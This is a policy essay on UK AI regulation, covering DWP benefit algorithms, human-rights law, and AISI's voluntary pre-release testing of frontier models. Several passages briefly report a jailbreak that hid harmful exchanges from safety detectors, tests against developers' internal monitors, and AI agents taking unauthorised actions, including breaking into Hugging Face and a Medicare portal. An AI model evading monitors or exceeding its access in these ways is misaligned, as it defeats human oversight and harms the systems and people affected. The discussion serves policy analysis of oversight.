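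DWP is now extending this approach to people who already receive the benefit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026) reports a trial of an AI model that picks claims for review, with staff again making all the decisions. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that DWP's own analyses also found disparities in several earlier pilot tools. The group campaigns against such systems, but it bases this claim on DWP's internal documents.

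### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI would require more than any of these duties. Each state that joins must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of how severe and likely the effects are. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of the people affected and require tests before a system's first use and after major changes. They must provide for documenting the risks, monitoring them and repeating the process throughout the system's life. The state must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses that are incompatible with human rights.

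These rules apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and states do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security.

Britain signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but had not ratified it by the start of December 2026. At the hearing in February, a committee member said that none of the other signatories had ratified it either. Until a state ratifies, the convention does not oblige it to set up any of these measures. Even after ratification, British courts could enforce them only if Parliament passed an act giving them effect in domestic law. A benefit claimant therefore cannot rely on the convention against DWP.

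Narayan told the committee that he saw no significant obstacles to implementing the convention, because it largely relies on each country's existing human rights law, but that the work was extensive. He described its application to private companies as an open question. This matters a lot because existing law falls furthest short of the convention when it comes to private companies. For example, if a company's chatbot gives people wrong information about how to register to vote, the company has no equality duty and the harm may not involve personal data, so it could easily have no legal duty to assess the risk to the election.

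### What Leslie told Parliament

David Leslie, who led the Turing's work on HUDERIA, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in July 2025 that one of the scandals of recent years was that "we have not enforced existing regulation" on data protection, intellectual property and monopolies (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). He wanted Parliament to start with transparency and accountability by requiring organisations to document how they chose, designed and tested a system, so that others could trace who made each important decision. He argued that because such a law would regulate people's practices, it would not have to be rewritten for each kind of technology.

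Leslie also warned that average scores can hide differences between groups. A system that is 80% accurate overall could be 98% accurate for one group and 40% for another, and developers who do not test each group separately will not notice. A duty to document tests would therefore achieve little unless it covered results for each group.

Ravi Naik, a lawyer who gave evidence alongside him, did not think accountability would be easy. Regulators find it hard to investigate these systems, and suing a private company over a violation of rights can cost more than £1 million, whereas claimants can often get legal aid to sue the government. Naik's firm had analysed four hypothetical uses of AI for the Ada Lovelace Institute, using a table that showed in green where existing law would protect people and in red where it would not. He told the committee that the table had much more red than green.

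Leslie and Naik are each partly right. Documentation is easy to require and would have given the Public Law Project much of the information it had to extract from the Department for Work and Pensions. But a document leads to a remedy only if somebody has the money and the legal standing to use it.

### The Joint Committee's recommendations

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September 2026, after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. It found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that existing laws mainly apply when somebody puts a system to use, and that regulators cannot test a system before its release or block it if the risks are unacceptable.

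Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations. The central one is an AI bill that would give full effect to the Framework Convention. Several others would change who has to assess an AI system and what happens afterwards:

- Everyone who designs, develops or deploys a high-risk system would have to carry out due diligence to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. How much they had to do would depend on their role and the gravity of the risk.
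- Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them.
- Organisations would have to tell people when they use AI with significant effects, and explain what they use it for.
- A single independent regulator would monitor harms, issue codes of practice and punish breaches.
- The law would make clear that a person's mere presence in the process does not count as meaningful human involvement.

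If suppliers had a due diligence duty, they could use the institutes' methods, such as HUDERIA or a safety case, to show that they had met it, and the regulator could set out the required steps in a code of practice. The duty would also make American developers and their British customers responsible for different parts of the evidence. At present, a council has a duty to consider bias in its AI housing agent but may be unable to get the developer's test results.

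Prior approval would be much harder to run. If each of England's roughly 300 councils wanted approval for three systems a year, the regulator would face around 900 applications annually, not counting those from police forces, hospitals or employers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's method for the NHS had the same problem of volume with workshops. The regulator could approve each supplier's system once and leave councils to assess how they use it. Approval would then provide little information about how a particular housing office uses the system, so the councils' assessments would still need to be good.

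The government had until 14 November 2026 to reply. On 1 December, Open Rights Group and nine other organisations posted their *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), complaining that the government had not replied.

### The ministers' case against broad new duties

Without a reply, the best statement of the government's position is Narayan's evidence of February 2026, which he gave before the change of prime minister. He has since kept responsibility for AI and now attends Cabinet. His argument had four parts:

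1. AI is a general-purpose way of analysing data, and organisations have the same legal responsibilities whether they use AI or a simpler statistical method.
2. Lawmakers can regulate better if they start from a specific harm. When ministers found that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, for example, they sought powers to include them.
3. Fixed rules may suit a fast-changing technology badly.
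4. Regulators can enforce most laws after a system's release, while the AI Security Institute (AISI) examines the most capable models beforehand.

Another minister, Baroness Lloyd, made a similar point the following month. In her answer in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026), she wrote that the UK already complies with its human rights obligations, including through the Human Rights Act.

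The first part is stronger than critics tend to admit, because Bridges won under general laws on privacy, data protection and equality, none of which mentions facial recognition. The force's real mistake was to leave too much to its officers' discretion, and a law written in 2017 specifically for machine learning might have missed that. But the Human Rights Act binds only public authorities and others carrying out public functions, so it does not apply to most private employers.

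The second part depends on ministers finding the gaps in AI regulation. When Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether the government had reviewed them, Narayan said he had not seen a single review covering all of them. He could speak for online safety, but not for regulators outside his department. A gap that delays a few thousand benefit payments probably will not get ministers' attention as quickly as one that affects bereaved families.

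The fourth part does not work for public services and workplaces. AISI tests frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, so its results don't show whether a benefits model flags too many disabled people. Enforcement after release also depends on somebody noticing the harm. A claimant whose advance arrives a week late has no reason to suspect an algorithm, and a picker who gets bad shifts may blame a supervisor. Baroness Chakrabarti, another member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which need approval before doctors can use them. Narayan thought AI was much more like the internet. A model that helps decide who gets money for food this week is closer to a medicine, though Narayan's comparison may be right for AI in general.

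The government's promised bill might not help either. Rijo quotes the King's Speech of July 2024, in which the government proposed requirements for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The models DWP uses to select claims are unlikely to be among them.

Ministers' worry about rigid rules is a reason to begin with a narrow duty. Parliament could require every public body to publish an assessment before it uses AI to help decide about someone's benefits, housing or liberty. The assessment would have to include error rates for each group, a comparison with the existing procedure and the reasons for going ahead. Publishing this would not show fraudsters which details make a claim look suspicious, and it would not require a new regulator, because courts already review how public bodies make decisions. The Department for Work and Pensions could publish such assessments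 without waiting for Parliament, starting with the model it is now testing for Universal Credit reviews.

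## How assessments reach decisions about releasing frontier models

A benefit claimant who thinks a government model discriminates can take the department to court, but Britain has no comparable way to challenge the release of a frontier model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is not a regulator, and it can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Neither AISI nor ministers can stop a release or set conditions for it, so AISI's findings change a release only if the developer chooses to act on them.

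### Who sees a finding, and what they can do

Suppose a developer gives AISI a model two weeks before its planned release, and the testers find a jailbreak that gets the model to help with a biological weapon. AISI tells the developer, which can repair the safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead anyway. AISI can also tell ministers, the security services and allied governments. Publishing the jailbreak before the developer has repaired the safeguards would be reckless, so the public may hear about it late or not at all.

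Developers have changed their safeguards in response to such findings. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations", and both companies published accounts of it in September 2025. Anthropic wrote that AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the company's detectors missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. OpenAI wrote that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had changed its software, rule enforcement and filters in response.

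These fixes are useful, but outsiders know about them only from the parties involved and cannot tell how many reports led to no change. All of them concern safeguards, and there is no documented case of a developer postponing or cancelling a release because of an AISI finding. The fixes may have made such steps unnecessary, or companies may not announce them.

A finding about what a model can do is harder for a developer to respond to than one about its safeguards, because the developer can patch a filter but not a capability. AISI's tests supported OpenAI's view that the Astra models had reached its "Critical" threshold, but OpenAI wrote the policy that sets out what must happen when a model reaches that threshold, and can change it.

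Ministers cannot block a model's release, but they can prepare for it. *Artificial Intelligence* (Westminster Brief, 2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with early access to the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable, and had used it to identify risks. Early access is valuable because defenders can use a model to find weaknesses, just as attackers can. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that officials using frontier AI found more than 400 flaws in public sector software. The government also says it has cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. At that speed, a department with two weeks' notice could fix a flaw before attackers got the model, while a department without notice would be exposed for about a week.

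Parliament is less well informed. On 7 September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that it had waited until that week for confirmation of a meeting it requested in July. Developers also withhold evidence. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), pointed out to the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report.

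### The models AISI did not get

At the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models for testing. In 2024, however, Computer Weekly reported that a Commons committee was concerned about reports that AISI could not get some models before their release. According to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*, the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models. In July 2026, MPs also raised concerns that Britain depends on models controlled from the United States and cannot be sure of keeping access to them (eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026)).

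In early September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about this in the Commons, and Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security" (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended it by saying that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither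 company had confirmed the request to Kelly before the article appeared.

The official's explanation is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos and Fable. American agencies may have finished reviewing those models before AISI received them, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. By then the three new models were already public, so it had apparently lost its chance to warn anyone before their release. It could presumably use them like any other customer once they were on sale, but a customer cannot switch off a model's safeguards. While it waited, AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised actions on 28 September, though it may have finished that testing before the request.

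### The plans of October

On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing frontier models again, including Gemini 4 Argon. The American request had interrupted testing, and AISI had also paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident in July.

Most of Narayan's plans aimed to defend Britain against models already in use. AISI would work with the culture department and the National Cyber Security Centre on ways to contain AI agents that get out of control. The government would also amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses.

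Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier" and how the law defined an incident. She also pointed out that it had taken months to detect and disclose that an OpenAI agent had got into Australia's Medicare portal. A developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so a reporting duty would need to come with a duty to monitor agents while they work.

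Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, compared the government's task with the creation of the factory inspectorate in 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Narayan rightly argued that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws, but the first four inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills. AISI has the expertise but no equivalent right, so the comparison supports the minister's critics at least as much as it supports the minister.

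AISI published its view of technical best practice for frontier developers, including the practices it considers most urgent and how it would develop them with industry and others. Developers do not have to follow this advice. It could become more important if Parliament ever requires them to follow good practice, because companies would find it much harder to comply only on paper if an outside body had already described what good practice involves.

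### Ten gaps in the law

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The right-hand column gives an example of each.

| Gap | What it can mean in Britain today |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Each developer chooses its own limits |
| No legal power to obtain models | A developer can refuse to let AISI test a model |
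| No independent verification of safety claims | The public has to take the developer's word |
| Too few controls on training, containment and use inside the company | A developer's staff can use a dangerous model before any outsider has tested it |
| No safety evidence before release | A developer can release a model without showing the government why it is safe |
| No compulsory incident reporting | A developer can keep quiet about an agent that escapes from a test |
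| No power to restrict or halt use | A minister can only ask the developer to stop |
| Too few safeguards for irreversible release | A developer can publish a model's weights, and nobody can recall the copies |
| Inadequate liability and redress | A hospital may get no compensation for an AI-assisted attack |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | An employee who reports a danger may lose their job |

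The committee wants the government to close all ten gaps, four of which depend on each other. To use a power to halt releases, an authority needs a limit on acceptable risk, evidence that a model exceeds it, and access to the model to check that evidence. Suppose ministers could halt the release of any model that posed an "unacceptable" risk, but nobody had defined the word. If AISI found that a model raised an attacker's chance of breaking into a hospital from 1% to 4%, the developer could say that 4% was acceptable, and a court would have no standard for judging that claim.

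The committee argues that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. AISI and other researchers would inform the decision. This is the right division of work because no test can show whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

Requiring developers to provide safety evidence before release would put the burden of proof on them, as a safety case does. This would suit an institute with a limited number of testers, since the developer would do most of the work and AISI could concentrate on checking it for mistakes.

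The committee does not think filling individual gaps will be enough. It suggests Britain may need five kinds of measure: laws against known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The general duty could be the most useful of these within Britain because legislators would not have to name each danger in advance. British employers have had a similar duty to protect their workers since 1974. But the duty on developers would be difficult to enforce while nobody outside the company had a right to see the model.

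### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November. He read parts of their letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day and then published all four pages. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They considered it highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement.

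Their main conclusion, about which they "remain highly uncertain", was that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham added that the prospect of AI improving itself had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes this last quotation to the letter, but in Byrne's transcript the words are Burnham's own.

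The directors also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems. In a safety case, this would be a reason not to build or release such a system until somebody had produced the evidence, but British law allows a developer to go ahead without it.

The letter had a quick effect on the prime minister's agenda, though Burnham said he was also acting on conversations with AI companies and other leaders. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces a new Cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham as its chair, and four principles for an international agreement:

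- People must be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks.
- AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham told MPs that the independent experts could work inside the AI companies. This could solve a problem that testing before release does not, which is that a company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before offering it to customers. But the principles do not cover who would appoint the experts, or what would happen if they and the company disagreed. When Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with them, Burnham replied that people at the leading companies had themselves said intervention was needed.

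### Should access stay voluntary?

The best argument for voluntary access is that it has given AISI more access than a law might. Companies have let AISI test models with safeguards disabled, which requires a lot of trust, and attack the monitoring systems they use internally. A company required by law to cooperate may hand over the minimum and have its lawyers check every answer. Britain is also a fairly small market, so a developer that found the law's demands unreasonable could launch there later or not at all.

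Supporters can also point out that the dispute in September lasted less than three weeks. AISI published its unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra during the dispute, which suggests that an institute can depend on developers' goodwill and still criticise them.

But none of this shows what happens when a developer has a strong reason to refuse. The arrangement is least reliable when a model is dangerous, a competitor is about to release a similar one, and each week of delay is expensive. In September, AISI lost access because of a request from the White House, although nobody had suggested that its tests were unreasonable. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the Commons science committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough (UK Parliament).

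Naming developers that refuse testing, as MPs proposed in 2024, would cost little and would not require a new law. AISI could publish a list of major releases and say whether it tested each one beforehand. The public learned about September's refusals from newspapers, so a list would at least make the information reliable. It would probably embarrass a company that wanted to look responsible, but it would not help against one following its own government's instructions.

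### Legal powers for AISI or a new regulator

In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that this regulator would be able to demand models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when someone identified a harm. The institute praised AISI's technical ability but argued that AISI's work was disconnected from regulatory action. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants a new oversight body, which would cover the whole AI supply chain.

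Parliament could instead give these powers to AISI, which already has the staff and the tests. This would be quicker than creating a new regulator. The Online Safety Act became law more than four years after the first white paper, and its main duties came into force only in 2025, even though the regulator, Ofcom, already existed. Frontier developers release several generations of models in that time.

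The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues against turning AISI into a regulator because this would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. It proposes making AISI independent of ministers without giving it regulatory powers. Britain has a similar arrangement in air safety, where one authority regulates the airlines and a separate body investigates accidents. The investigators do not punish anyone, which makes it easier for pilots to talk to them frankly.

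Splitting the roles would protect only some of this trust, because if AISI had to pass its findings to a regulator that could stop a release, developers would know that anything they showed AISI might be used against them. But the people who run the tests would not have to defend a decision to allow or forbid a model. A regulator could also ask for evidence that AISI does not collect. For example, the Royal Statistical Society wants regulators to be able to require evidence on how accurately high-risk systems work for different groups of people.

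Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, which is a serious problem for any British law. Suppose Parliament had banned the sale of new frontier models in Britain until AISI had tested them for two weeks. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to delay their British launches until the US government let AISI have the models. The lost sales would have given them a reason to press the White House for a quick decision. But they could still have launched in America on 22 September, and a criminal outside Britain could have used the models against a British hospital that day.

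A national power to halt a release would therefore protect British customers from a faulty product much better than it would protect Britain from attack. It would offer even less protection against an open-weight model, which anyone can download from abroad. These limits are a good reason to seek an international agreement, but they don't justify waiting for one, because already having a legal standard for access and evidence would give Britain something specific to propose to other countries.

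The most sensible first step would be a narrow law that gives AISI a right to test the most capable models before their British release and leaves the release decision to someone else. The minister could decide until a regulator exists, with published reasons and a right of appeal. Developers could still give AISI more access than the law required. The Tony Blair Institute also favours a narrow bill, with technical details such as thresholds and test methods left to later rules. That flexibility would matter because AISI's own tests have sometimes become too easy within months.

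### Turning AISI towards the assurance industry

Cavanaugh and Camilleri draw a different lesson from September. Since AISI can no longer count on privileged access, they want it to do more for the companies that test and certify AI, which would be valuable whatever the White House decides. They propose that AISI keep developing Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes already use. AISI would also help write the requirements for firms that test AI in critical services. The national accreditation body, UKAS, could then certify the firms that meet them, giving government departments a list of suppliers.

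The industry employs 12,500 people in Britain and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government has estimated that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support, which looks optimistic because the industry would have to grow almost twentyfold in a few years. The proposal does not depend on that estimate. AISI cannot examine how every council, hospital and bank uses a model, but a certified firm could test a council's housing agent with the council's own permissions and letters.

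Private evaluation would do little to influence the release of frontier models. Like government institutes, private firms need the developer's permission to test a model before release, and they have less influence. A developer that pays for its own evaluation can also choose a lenient evaluator. Certification can set minimum standards of competence, but a competent firm may still hesitate to fail its largest customer. If developers have to buy evaluations, it would be safer for a public body to choose the evaluator and charge the developer.

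Cavanaugh and Camilleri recognise that ministers would have to widen AISI's remit, and warn against overstretching its staff. That warning is also a reason to keep the training and certification of assurance firms separate from model testing, since hardly any organisations could test an unreleased model with its safeguards disabled, while many could help with training and certification.

### Where legislation stands

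As of 5 December 2026, Britain has no law that requires frontier developers to submit a model for testing or show that it is safe before release, and no law that gives AISI or a minister the power to block a release. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government has not introduced a bill to do this.

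In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Soon afterwards, at the Labour conference, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary data centres and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought this overstated the law. A developer can train on material it owns or has licensed, and one that copies without permission is more likely to face a civil claim than a prosecution. The argument also does not apply to models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

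The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest thing to legislation on the subject. It would tighten the rules for essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The amendments Narayan promised in October could partly close the gap in incident reporting that the committee identified, depending on whom they cover. As announced, none of them would give AISI access to a model. On 30 November, the government promised another amendment, which would commit it to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

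The government also said in November that the Budget had allocated another £500 million to frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. By parliamentary convention, the government has until mid-January to respond to the ten gaps the committee identified.
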